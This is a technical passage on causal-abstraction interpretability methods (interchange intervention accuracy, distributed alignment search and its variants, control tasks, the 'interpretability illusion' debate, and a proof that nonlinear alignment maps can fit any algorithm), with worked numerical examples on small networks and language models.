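If an algorithm matches the network's computation on only some inputs, a different one may match it on the rest. Pîslar and colleagues therefore build combined algorithms, which divide the inputs into sets and give each set its own algorithm. For example, to add three numbers X, Y and Z, a combined algorithm might compute X + Y first when X is at most 3, and Y + Z first when X is between 4 and 6.

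Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, then tested several algorithms at each layer. Up to layer 4, they could find X, Y and Z separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, every partial sum had an intermediate score. X + Y scored highest, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can't use Z when it reaches Y. They take the gradual change to mean that a layer represents different quantities for different inputs, although an average score for each layer would also fit other explanations.

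One algorithm scored 100% at every layer. Its only variable is the total X + Y + Z, so it says nothing about how the network reaches the answer. Any input can be assigned to this trivial algorithm without lowering the score. The researchers therefore measure two things:

- faithfulness, which is the IIA within the sets of inputs
- strength, which is the share of inputs assigned to an algorithm other than the trivial one

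The goal is to explain as many inputs as possible at a chosen minimum faithfulness. For each algorithm, the method starts with the inputs that have the most successful swaps and adds others while the IIA stays above the minimum. It keeps the largest of these sets, then repeats the process with the remaining inputs. It assigns any inputs left at the end to the trivial algorithm.

In a small example from the paper with eight inputs, the better of two algorithms has an IIA of 29%. Restricting it to five inputs raises its IIA to 45% but leaves the other three unexplained. On the addition task, combined algorithms explained more inputs than single ones when the minimum IIA was between 90% and 100%, but not when it was 80%.

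In the second task, each input is a logical expression that joins two truth values, X and Y, with "and" or "or". A "not" may come before X, Y or the whole expression, in any combination, which makes 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, no single algorithm explained more than 50% of the inputs with 100% faithfulness. Combining an algorithm that stores X with one that stores X′, the value of X after any "not" in front of it, raised this to 75%. Another combination reached 88%.

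However, a swap that does nothing can produce some of these figures. X is true in 32 of the 64 inputs. Swapping X among those inputs never changes it, so doing nothing is always right, and the algorithm that stores X already explains 50% of inputs with perfect faithfulness. Of the other 32 inputs, 16 have the same value of X′, so the second algorithm can explain those in the same way, bringing the total to 48 inputs, or 75%. The learned alignments may well do more than nothing, but this result doesn't show it. The 88% is better evidence, because a swap that does nothing could explain at most 75% for that combination.

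At 80% faithfulness, every algorithm the researchers compared, single or combined, could explain all 64 inputs, so several different algorithms must have scored at least 80% at the same layer. For the algorithms that store X or X′, 80% is only slightly better than the 75% that swapping nothing would score over all pairs. That baseline is high because the swap changes the variable in half the pairs and the answer in only half of those.

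Dividing the inputs also reduces the number of swaps that test the explanation, because the faithfulness score leaves out swaps between sets. If one set contains 50% of the inputs and another 25%, then 75% of the inputs count as explained, but only 0.5² + 0.25² = 31% of all pairs have both inputs in the same set.

A network may also use several methods on the same input, and then dividing up the inputs won't separate them. For example, Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a mixture of position, the name or item in the question, and a pointer to the answer. The table shows how closely this mixture matched the model's answers (1 is a perfect match) before and after they removed one part, for lists with three items in each group.

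| Mixture | Answer comes first in its group | Answer comes last in its group |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Without the name or item in the question | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Without the pointer | 0.69 | 0.92 |

Position mattered in both cases, but the method that supplemented it depended on where the answer came in its group. Someone who tested only questions about the last item could easily have missed the pointer. The full mixture's average fell from 0.95 to 0.85 when the researchers assumed that the positional signal always picks out exactly one group and does not spread over its neighbours.

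### A different variable with almost the same score

IIA compares only outputs, so a variable can score well even if the network stores something else that usually has the same effect. In their 2023 DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues found a likely example in BERT. They reused the sentence task and algorithm from 2020, whose key variable is the relation between the two words that differ.

The researchers looked for this relation in the vector that BERT uses to make its final prediction. They also tested an algorithm that stores the identity of one of the two words and computes the relation later. The table shows the scores at layer 9.

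| Directions for each variable | Relation between the words | Identity of one word | Identity of one word, using half of the relation's directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| 128 | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| 256 | 100% | 96% | 98% |

For the last column, the researchers found the directions that carry the relation and froze them. They then learned a second rotation within those directions to look for the word. If BERT had stored only "implies" or "does not imply" there, they could not have recovered the word. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the apparent relation was two word identities stored side by side.

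In a network trained on hierarchical equality, the variable "first pair matches" scored up to 99%, but the same test, a search for the first object within that variable's directions, scored only 50% to 51%, which is chance. That network seems to keep the relation and discard the objects. So two variables with almost perfect scores led to different conclusions about what the networks store.

The BERT result is less certain than it looks because of how the researchers built the pairs for word identity. To give each swapped-in word a clear relation to the word it would be compared with, they chose only words that were more general or more specific than that word. But a very general word such as "animal" will probably be the more general one in its original pair too. When it is, moving the relation predicts the same answer as moving the word, so a place that stored only the relation could score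 well on both.

Words of intermediate generality would separate the two hypotheses. "Dog" is more general than "poodle" but more specific than "animal". If "dog" is compared with "poodle" in the source and with "animal" in the base, moving the relation would give a different answer from moving the word. A score on such pairs alone would be much more informative than the 97% or 98% average.

The table also shows that a score can be lower because the search missed better directions. A direct search for word identity with 128 directions reached 93% in the best of three attempts, but a search within the relation's 256 directions found 128 that scored 98%. The direct search could have chosen those same directions, so the 93% understates how well that layer fits the word-identity algorithm.

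### Failures with no visible pattern

Failures are "random" here if they don't follow any property of the inputs that researchers can identify. A particular swap doesn't fail by chance, because a network normally gives the same output each time it runs the same swap.

The swap itself may cause an intermediate score. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that many common interventions produce activations unlike those a network has on ordinary inputs. This is sometimes harmless, but it can also trigger dormant behaviour. A swap might then fail even though the algorithm correctly describes what the network does on ordinary inputs. Unusual activations can also produce false successes. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) demonstrates that a swap can give the predicted answer through a pathway the network doesn't normally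 use.

We can test whether the failures are random by comparing the groups with what chance would produce. If every swap among 512 inputs had an independent 78% chance of success, both directions would succeed for about 61% of pairs, spread evenly over the inputs. We would then expect only about 0.002 fully joined groups with 19 or more members. Allowing 2% of the joins to be missing would make the groups slightly larger, but still far smaller than those in the logic task, where dividing the inputs by o1 and o2 should put about three quarters of them in one group.

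Geiger and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2020 for their group of 98 examples in BERT. They also found groups of 63, 47 and 37. The examples in the largest group used only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words, so they covered a small, related set of meanings. Many of the swaps within these groups changed the model's answer, unlike swaps between two English-speaking cities, so the groups are useful evidence despite their small size.

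Large groups are strong evidence against random failure, but the absence of groups doesn't prove that failures are random. The search may have missed them, or success may depend on a property of the pair that doesn't divide the inputs into groups.

### Two networks that both score 81%

Networks can get the same intermediate score for different reasons, so an IIA of 81% doesn't mean that a network carries out 81% of the algorithm. In the logic task, suppose we test two hypothetical networks for the final answer, (o1 and o2) or o3, and both score 81%. In network A, the place we swap holds only o3. In network B, it holds the final answer, but 3 in 16 swaps fail for reasons unrelated to the inputs.

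| Pairs | Share of pairs | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "o1 and o2" is the same in both inputs | 62.5% | 100% | 81.25% |
| It differs, and the source's o3 is true | 18.75% | 100% | 81.25% |
| It differs, and the source's o3 is false | 18.75% | 0% | 81.25% |
| All pairs | 100% | 81.25% | 81.25% |

Network A doesn't contain the proposed variable. It hasn't combined o3 with the other two values at this point, and an alignment for o3 would score 100%. In network B, the proposed variable is correct, and the researcher should look for whatever disrupts the swaps. Giving both networks 81% credit would hide that only the explanation of network A needs a new variable.

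A third network could follow the algorithm perfectly on 90% of inputs and fail every swap that involves any of the other 10%. Each swap uses two inputs, so the network's score would be 0.9 × 0.9, which is also 81%. In this case the researcher should keep the variable but state which inputs the algorithm applies to.

The difference between A and B also matters for predicting scores on new data. If "o1 and o2" were true for half of the inputs instead of a quarter, network A's score would fall to 75%. If it were never true, the score would rise to 100%, although the place would still hold only o3. Network B would score about 81% in both cases.

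## Linear alignment maps and what search can find with them

The simplest alignments give each variable its own group of neurons, but there is no particular reason to expect a network to store variables that way. Each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations before it, so it can read a value spread over fifty neurons as easily as one held in a single neuron. A single neuron can also contribute to several values at once. Geiger and colleagues trace this idea to work on distributed representations in the 1980s. In such a network, swapping whole neurons moves pieces of several variables together, so an algorithm can score poorly even if the network implements it.

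A linear alignment map re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, each of which is a weighted sum of the old ones. Researchers then swap some of the new coordinates instead of some of the neurons.

### Rotating the "and" network

The 2023 "and" network scored 93.75% because its first hidden neuron, h1, mixes the two inputs. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. We can undo this by rotating the hidden values by −20 degrees:

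y1 = 0.940·h1 + 0.342·h2

y2 = −0.342·h1 + 0.940·h2

Substituting the formulas for h1 and h2 gives y1 = x1 and y2 = x2, so each new coordinate holds exactly one input. We now align "first input" with y1 instead of h1 and repeat the swap that failed, with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1):

1. In the new coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1).
2. Replacing the base's y1 with the source's gives (1, 1).
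3. Rotating back gives h1 = 0.598 and h2 = 1.282.
4. The total is 1.879, which exceeds the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs True, as the algorithm does.

Swapping h1 directly gave a total of only 1.537. The other 15 swaps also succeed, because each one now produces the same hidden values as an ordinary run on the mixed input. IIA rises to 100%, although we haven't changed the network's weights.

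However, any angle between −14 and −23 degrees gives the same 100% score as −20 degrees, because a slightly wrong rotation still leaves every total on the correct side of the threshold.

### Distributed alignment search

Nobody can work out the right rotation by hand for a layer with hundreds of neurons, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from examples:

1. Choose a layer (and, in a language model, a token), and decide how many coordinates each variable gets.
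2. Start with a random rotation.
3. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations.
4. Replace the variable's coordinates in the base with those from the source, rotate the result back, and let the network finish its run.
5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the same swap.
6. Adjust the rotation slightly to bring the two outputs closer together. The network and the algorithm stay fixed.
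7. Repeat with many pairs, then measure IIA on pairs that the search has not used.

For one variable, steps 3 and 4 replace the base's activations with

h_new = Rᵀ[(I − P)·R·h_b + P·R·h_s].

Here h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source, R is the rotation, and Rᵀ reverses it. P keeps the variable's coordinates and sets the rest to zero, while I − P does the opposite. With several variables, each one has its own coordinates and its own source. (Strictly, R can be any orthogonal matrix, so it may also include a reflection.)

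Step 6 uses gradient descent, which needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the rotation changes. IIA doesn't, because it stays the same until an answer flips. DAS therefore minimises the cross-entropy loss

Loss(R) = −Σ log p(A(b, X ← s)), summed over the training pairs,

where p(A(b, X ← s)) is the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer after the swap. If that probability is 0.9, the pair adds about 0.11 to the loss, and if it is 0.1, the pair adds about 2.30.

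When a variable gets only one coordinate, the swap simplifies to

h_new = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)·v,

where v is a direction of length one and v·h is the weighted sum of the activations with the entries of v as weights. The direction does two jobs in this formula. It reads how much the source and the base differ, and it writes that difference into the base. Several of the disputes about DAS come down to whether a network itself uses the same direction for both jobs.

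### Results on hierarchical equality

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on networks they had trained on hierarchical equality. The networks had three hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons and made no errors on the task. The table shows the best IIA at each layer, measured on the training pairs.

| Algorithm | Search method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores both equalities | DAS | 100% | 67% | 53% |
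| Stores both equalities | Brute force over neurons | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| Stores the first object | DAS | 52% | 55% | 52% |
| Stores the first object | Brute force over neurons | 50% | 51% | 54% |

DAS found a perfect alignment in layer 1, where a search over neurons would have suggested that the network doesn't compute the two equalities. By layer 3 the score is close to chance, probably because the network has already combined the equalities into its answer and no longer represents them separately.

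DAS had the same freedom to choose a rotation for the rival algorithm, which stores only the first object, and gained almost nothing from it. In networks this small, then, the search doesn't produce a high score for just any hypothesis. (A high score can still belong to the wrong variable, as the word relation in BERT showed.)

The comparison with brute force is a little unfair, since that search tried only groups of adjacent neurons. When the researchers took the best DAS rotation and moved it to the nearest alignment with whole neurons, it scored 73%, well above the 60% that brute force had found but still far below 100%.

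Accuracy also rose with the number of coordinates. In the 16-neuron network, it was 88% with one coordinate per equality, 97% with two and 100% with eight. The network evidently spreads each equality over more than one coordinate, even though an equality is either true or false.

### Learning how many coordinates to swap

DAS requires researchers to choose the number of coordinates in advance. A layer with 1,024 activations allows 1,024 choices, and testing each one means learning another rotation. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number of coordinates along with the rotation.

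The method puts the rotated coordinates in order and gives each variable the stretch between two movable boundaries, b₁ and b₂. Coordinate k then gets the weight

m_k = σ((k − b₁)/β) × σ((b₂ − k)/β),

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. During training, the swap mixes the source and base values of each coordinate in proportion to this weight. With boundaries at 0 and 100 and β = 10, coordinate 90 takes 73% of its value from the source and coordinate 110 takes 27%. Gradient descent can therefore move a boundary gradually. The method lowers β as training goes on, which pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, and rounds them at the end so that the final test uses ordinary swaps.

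Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to determine whether a price lies between two limits, and Alpaca was correct 85% of the time. They tested four algorithms at seven layers. One algorithm checks the price against the lower limit before combining the result with the upper limit, and another checks the price against each limit separately. Both reached an IIA of at least 85%. The other two, which store the midpoint of the limits or the whole interval, peaked at about 72%.

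A random rotation scored about 50% for the first two algorithms and 60% for the other two. So the algorithms the researchers rejected still gained 12 points from the search, about half the gap between the random baseline and Alpaca's own accuracy. The model might represent something related to a midpoint or an interval, or the search might have found a way to influence the answer even though the model represents neither. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, but they do show that an improvement over a random rotation isn't enough to support an algorithm.

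### Finding the right place first

Researchers using Boundless DAS still have to choose a layer and a token, or repeat the search at each one. PLOT, which Chang and colleagues released in May 2026, first narrows down where to search by comparing the effects of swaps.

PLOT swaps each candidate site in the network and records how the output probabilities change. It also swaps each variable in the algorithm and records how the algorithm's output changes. Swapping a site that holds a variable should have similar effects to swapping the variable itself. To match all the variables to sites at once, PLOT uses optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution of mass onto another with the lowest total penalty. Each variable starts with the same amount of mass, and the penalty for sending it to a site is larger when the site's effects differ more from the variable's. The sites that receive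 the most mass from a variable are the best candidates for holding it.

Researchers can then build a swap directly from those sites without gradient descent, using a separate set of pairs to choose how many sites to include and how far to move their activations. Or they can run DAS only at the places PLOT selects. The table gives the IIA on test pairs and the total running time.

| Task | DAS at every place | PLOT, then DAS | PLOT alone |
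|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | 99.7%, 184 seconds | not tested | 99.3%, 4 seconds |
| Four-bit binary addition | 99.1%, 55 seconds | 99.1%, 15 seconds | 93.6%, 20 seconds |
| Multiple choice in Gemma-2 2B | 89.6%, 510 minutes | 87.5%, 25 minutes | 86.1%, 68 minutes |

(For the last two tasks, "PLOT alone" is the version that first picks a timestep or layer and then searches among its principal components.)

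PLOT followed by DAS was about 3.6 times as fast as the full search on binary addition and 20 times as fast on multiple choice. The small loss of accuracy on multiple choice came almost entirely from the variable for the correct option's position, whose accuracy fell from 92.2% to 88.1%.

On the equality task, PLOT alone reached 99.3% by selecting individual neurons, without any rotation. This suggests that part of the 2023 gap came from the brute-force method's weak search over neurons. The comparison is imperfect because PLOT ran on a different network and could combine neurons that were not adjacent and move their activations by more or less than a plain swap would.

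A full DAS search can miss good alignments too, as the search for word identity in BERT did. For the multiple-choice variable that holds the answer letter, DAS scored 87.0%, while a simpler method that selects a subset of the principal components scored 94.4%. Those components also span a linear subspace, so DAS could in principle have found an alignment at least as good.

### Searching networks that have learned nothing

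DAS adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs match the algorithm's, so the search might find directions that produce the right outputs even when the network doesn't use the variable.

Geiger and colleagues tested distributed alignment search (DAS) on networks with random weights, which got the hierarchical equality task right only half the time. In small networks, DAS could not raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above chance. But when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, IIA rose, even though these networks had learned nothing.

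A very wide random layer contains a great many arbitrary combinations of the input. Some will happen to correlate with "first pair matches", and changing others will happen to push the output the right way. With enough neurons, DAS can find a direction that partly does both. Geiger and colleagues take the small-network result as a sign that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. Because DAS does better on wide random networks, an untrained network used for comparison should be as wide as the trained one.

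Another warning sign is an IIA higher than the network's ordinary accuracy. These random networks answered at chance, so any IIA well above 50% means that the swapped runs matched the algorithm better than the normal runs did. A swap that only moved an existing variable would be unlikely to cause that improvement.

### Control tasks with arbitrary answers

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) examined the same worry in trained language models, using a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks. In one task, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". An interchange intervention should transfer the subject's number from one sentence to the other and so change the verb the model predicts.

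Each task also has a control version that replaces the two answers with "dog" and "give". The sentences still fall into the same two groups, but nothing in English connects a plural subject with "give". If a method can make the model produce these answers too, part of its success on the real task must come from the method's own flexibility.

Instead of IIA, Arora and colleagues used a graded measure, the natural logarithm of the factor by which a swap shifts the odds between the two answers. If "is" was eight times as likely as "are" before the swap and "are" is four times as likely as "is" afterwards, the odds have shifted by a factor of 32, for a score of about 3.5. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control. The table shows averages over all the tasks for two sizes of the Pythia language model, with every method limited to one direction.

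| Method | Effect, 1B | Selectivity, 1B | Effect, 6.9B | Selectivity, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between group averages | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but subtracting the control removes about 70% of it in the 1B model, and the probe then scores higher. (The probe's selectivity can exceed its effect because some swaps shift the control answers in the wrong direction.) DAS is the only method here that uses the model's outputs during training, and Arora and colleagues attribute much of its advantage to that.

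Part of the effect DAS finds in the control task may be real, since a trained model probably does distinguish singular from plural subjects. The artefact is the link from number to "dog" and "give", which requires a direction that varies with the subject's number and affects how likely the model is to output those words. DAS also found effects in a 1B model that had been initialised but not trained.

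The same control would work for IIA. Researchers could give the algorithm arbitrary answers, repeat the search, and report both scores.

### A direction that reads one thing and writes another

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained how a swap can give the right output without touching the part of the network that does the work. Their smallest example takes a number x, computes three hidden values and outputs x again:

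h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The value h3 carries x to the output. The value h1 is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The value h2 is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is zero on every input.

Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5. Swapping only h1 or only h2 leaves the output at 1. The direction halfway between h1 and h2 is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values of the base and the source differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0). Adding that part to the base's hidden values gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

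Swapping h3 would have produced the same result, and this holds for every pair of inputs, so both directions have an IIA of 100%. But swapping along v copies x from h1, which has no effect on the output, into h2, which the network never otherwise uses. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

They then looked for the effect in GPT-2, using the task with sentences about Mary and John. They searched two places at layer 8 for a direction that holds the order of the two names. One was the layer's MLP, a block of neurons that computes 3,072 activations and reduces them to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on those 768 numbers, so the MLP has many disconnected directions. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output.

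Every swap in this experiment should make GPT-2 prefer the other name. The table shows how much of the model's original preference each swap removed on average, and how often the answer changed. A removal of more than 100% means the preference reversed.

| Swap | Preference removed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
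| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, swapping just the learned direction had a much bigger effect than swapping the entire block, and removing the disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. Nothing in the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so the researchers removed the part that three important attention heads, which copy a name to the output, cannot read. This made little difference. The residual direction was also close to the one that most strongly affects which name those heads attend to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

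This illusion persisted when Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and sentence templates, and it also appeared in larger subspaces, with 100 dimensions. They recommend searching in places like the residual stream, which all the information at a token must pass through to reach later layers, and checking the result with evidence other than the final output.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They regard the directions as facts about how networks represent information.

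Their main objection is that the test that removes the disconnected part would also reject h3 in the small network, the direction everyone agrees is genuine. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). With base 1 and source 5, a swap using only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5.

The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5. The illusory direction also gives 5 when rescaled. Without rescaling it gives 2.6, so it keeps more of its effect than h3 does. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't pick out the genuine direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

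Makelov and colleagues had partly conceded this. They note that rotating the hidden layer of the small network can make the two directions exchange roles, so the example alone doesn't show that one is real and the other illusory. Their argument relies on GPT-2, where attention heads and MLPs are separate components with different functions. A rotation that made the illusory direction genuine would have to mix these components.

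The two groups also disagree about the 4.2%. Wu and colleagues read it as a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They object to measuring the preference instead, because a swap that lowers one name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% removes half of the preference without changing the answer. This criticism of the measure is fair, but GPT-2's preferences on this task are much stronger. It favours the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7% of that preference would leave odds of between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that a few components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

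The low score is reassuring for anyone using IIA, because nobody would have accepted an alignment at 4.2%. A second experiment produced illusory directions that often changed the answer, for example making GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". But Wu and colleagues object that each direction came from a single pair of facts and was not tested on others, and that the algorithm was trivial because it only returned the source's answer. Under those conditions, a high score would mean very little even without an illusion.

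I think the most convincing evidence for the word "illusion" comes from another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. If a direction exists regardless of a layer's weights, finding it isn't evidence of what the layer has learned. Wu and colleagues' own results support the same practical advice. Their search for the order of the names reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream at layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. No attention head in that layer scored above zero, but the combined output of all its heads reached about 48%, so the information seems to be spread across them.

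### Activations outside their normal range

A natural check for illusory directions would be whether a swap produces activations that the network never has on ordinary inputs. In GPT-2, the MLP's output normally differs little between the two orders of the names, but after the illusory swap it differed strongly, as we would expect if the swap had activated a dormant direction.

This check alone can't show whether an alignment is right, as the small network illustrates. Ordinary inputs only produce hidden values of the form (x, 0, x). The illusory swap produced (3, 2, 1) and the genuine swap of h3 produces (1, 0, 5), neither of which has that form. Replacing part of a layer usually creates a combination of values that no input would, whether or not the alignment is right. The 2025 paper *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found the same ambiguity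 across many common interventions.

A more useful check is which coordinates have left their usual range. In the illusory swap, h2 moves from a constant 0 to 2, and the output changes only because of this. In the genuine swap, h3 takes a value it often has, and only its combination with h1 is new.

### A carry that the search could not find

A flexible search can also fail. In November 2026, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reported the low carry scores mentioned earlier, 1.6% and 12.5% on 64 held-out problems. It used Boundless DAS on two training stages of the same 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3.

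The search had plenty of freedom. It used 1,024 training pairs, four layers, two text positions and three random seeds, and the subspaces it found spanned just over half of the layer's 4,096 dimensions. If DAS could always create an effect in a wide layer, it should have done so here. But the test was demanding, because a swap succeeded only if one digit changed as the carry predicted and the rest of the answer stayed the same. In the earlier checkpoint, the other digits stayed the same in only 62.5% of swaps, so the intervention often corrupted the answer without moving the carry.

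Probes on the same two checkpoints read the incoming carry from the end of the prompt with 71% and 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect on the answer than pushing them in random directions. Replacing the full activations of the eight tokens before the calculation, at layer 27, never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts.

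Chang and colleagues, by contrast, found carries with 99.1% IIA in their binary-addition network. That network reads one pair of digits at a time and passes only 16 numbers from each step to the next, so those numbers must contain the carry. Olmo-3 writes out its reasoning and can attend to every earlier token. It may recompute the carry from the digits or keep copies in several places, and a swap at one token would then have little effect.

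The failure therefore doesn't show that the model works without a carry. The search covered only four of the 32 layers, and it may have missed a good rotation even there. The model could also represent the carry in a non-linear form that no rotation can separate. Researchers would then need a non-linear alignment map, which has even more freedom to fit an algorithm that the network doesn't follow.

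## Why unrestricted alignment maps make any algorithm fit

DAS searches only among rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear alignment maps. The map only has to be invertible, so that researchers can turn the swapped coordinates back into activations. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers may use any invertible map, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that solves that task, with an IIA of 100%.

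### Fitting an algorithm that the network doesn't use

We can see how this works in a tiny network that computes logical "and". Its two hidden neurons copy the inputs, so h1 = x1 and h2 = x2, and it outputs True if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.5. The algorithm under test first computes D, which is true if the two inputs differ, and then outputs True if the first input is 1 and D is false. The algorithm gives the right answer for all four input pairs, but the network never compares its inputs.

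If we allow only rotations as alignment maps, we can see the mismatch in the IIA. When we align D with one rotated coordinate, the best rotation succeeds on 13 of the 16 pairs (81.25%), only one more than if we swap nothing.

A non-linear map can reach 100%. We start by giving each hidden state that the network produces a pair of identical labels:

- (0, 0) becomes (1, 1)
- (0, 1) becomes (2, 2)
- (1, 0) becomes (3, 3)
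- (1, 1) becomes (4, 4)

These labels are the new coordinates. We align D with the first label, so a swap takes the first label from the source and keeps the second from the base. With base (1, 0) and source (0, 0), the swap gives (1, 3). No ordinary input has these coordinates, so we can choose which activations they represent. The two labels identify both inputs, so we can look up the algorithm's answer for this pair. The answer is True, so we choose activations that make the network output True, such as (2, 0).

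The table gives a choice of activations for every pair, followed by the network's output.

| | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 0) | (0, 0) F | (−1, 0) F | (−2, 0) F | (−3, 0) F |
| Base (0, 1) | (−4, 0) F | (0, 1) F | (−5, 0) F | (−6, 0) F |
| Base (1, 0) | (2, 0) T | (−7, 0) F | (1, 0) F | (3, 0) T |
| Base (1, 1) | (4, 0) T | (−8, 0) F | (−9, 0) F | (1, 1) T |

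All 16 outputs match the algorithm's, so IIA is 100%, even though the network only copies its inputs. The 16 activation vectors are all different, so the map is invertible on them, and we can extend it to all other values while keeping it invertible.

The map fits the algorithm because we wrote the algorithm's answers into it. To fit a different algorithm for "and", we would only need to change the off-diagonal entries. The diagonal entries must stay the same because swapping an input with itself leaves the network's output unchanged.

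### The five assumptions

The theorem extends this trick to networks with many layers and an unlimited number of inputs. It has five assumptions:

1. The inputs can go in a numbered list, even an endless one. This is true of all texts and all digital images, but not of all real numbers.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. Every answer is still reachable from every layer. For each answer, some activations lead to it without a tie, even if no input produces those activations.
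4. The algorithm fits inside the network. Each variable gets its own coordinate, later steps go in later layers, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

The fourth assumption rules out some algorithms. For example, one with ten steps that must happen in order won't fit in a network with three layers. But modern language models are large enough that most reasonable algorithms would fit.

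Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability one, if we ignore rounding, even though ReLU turns every negative number into zero. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this ten times, and never found two inputs with the same activations. The third assumption can fail if a model's final layer is too narrow for its vocabulary, but earlier research suggests that language models can produce nearly all of their tokens in practice.

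### How the proof works

Sutter and colleagues build the map one layer at a time, in much the same way as the table above:

1. They give every activation vector that can reach the layer a unique label in each coordinate. These vectors can go in a numbered list, and there are far more real numbers than places in such a list, so the labels never run out.
2. A swap mixes labels from different runs. Since no layer loses information, the labels together determine what the algorithm should output. The spare coordinate is necessary because no swap changes it, so it always holds the base's label.
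3. They choose activations that lead to that output. The third assumption guarantees one suitable vector, and tiny changes to it don't change the output, so there are infinitely many others nearby. Each mixture of labels can have its own vector, and none of these has to be a vector that an ordinary run produces.
4. They extend the map to all the remaining activation vectors so that it is invertible everywhere.

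The resulting map is an infinite lookup table. It can give unrelated labels to two almost identical activation vectors, so it may look nothing like a map a researcher would accept as an explanation.

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that gradient descent can find one from limited examples or that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. If we had built the earlier table from only three of the four inputs, it would have had no entries for the seven pairs that involve the fourth.

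The fifth assumption does very little to exclude networks that can't do the task. In the table, a network's own errors would affect only the swaps of an input with itself. If a network gets a share e of its n inputs wrong, the same construction gives a single variable an IIA of 1 − e/n. With 1,000 inputs and an ordinary accuracy of 50%, the IIA is 99.95%.

### Learned maps on hierarchical equality

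To find out whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiments with three kinds of map:

- The identity map leaves the activations as they are, and a search picks which neurons to swap.
- An orthogonal map is the kind that DAS uses.
- A reversible network is a non-linear map made of layers that can be undone exactly.

Each layer of a reversible network splits its input into two halves, p and q, and computes

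p′ = p + F(q)

q′ = q + G(p′).

F and G can be any small neural networks. To reverse the layer, we subtract G(p′) from q′ to recover q, then subtract F(q) from p′ to recover p. Adding layers or making F and G wider lets the map represent more complicated functions.

The tested network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons, and each object in the input was a set of four random numbers. The researchers trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones. Each pair of objects matched half the time, so IIA would be about 50% if nothing were swapped.

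The orthogonal maps gave the same pattern as the original DAS study, with a large drop in accuracy in the third layer for the algorithm that stores both equalities. The non-linear maps, which were reversible networks with ten layers, scored close to 100% in every layer of the network being studied. Someone using the orthogonal maps would conclude that the two equalities are easiest to find early in the network, but that difference between layers disappears with the non-linear maps.

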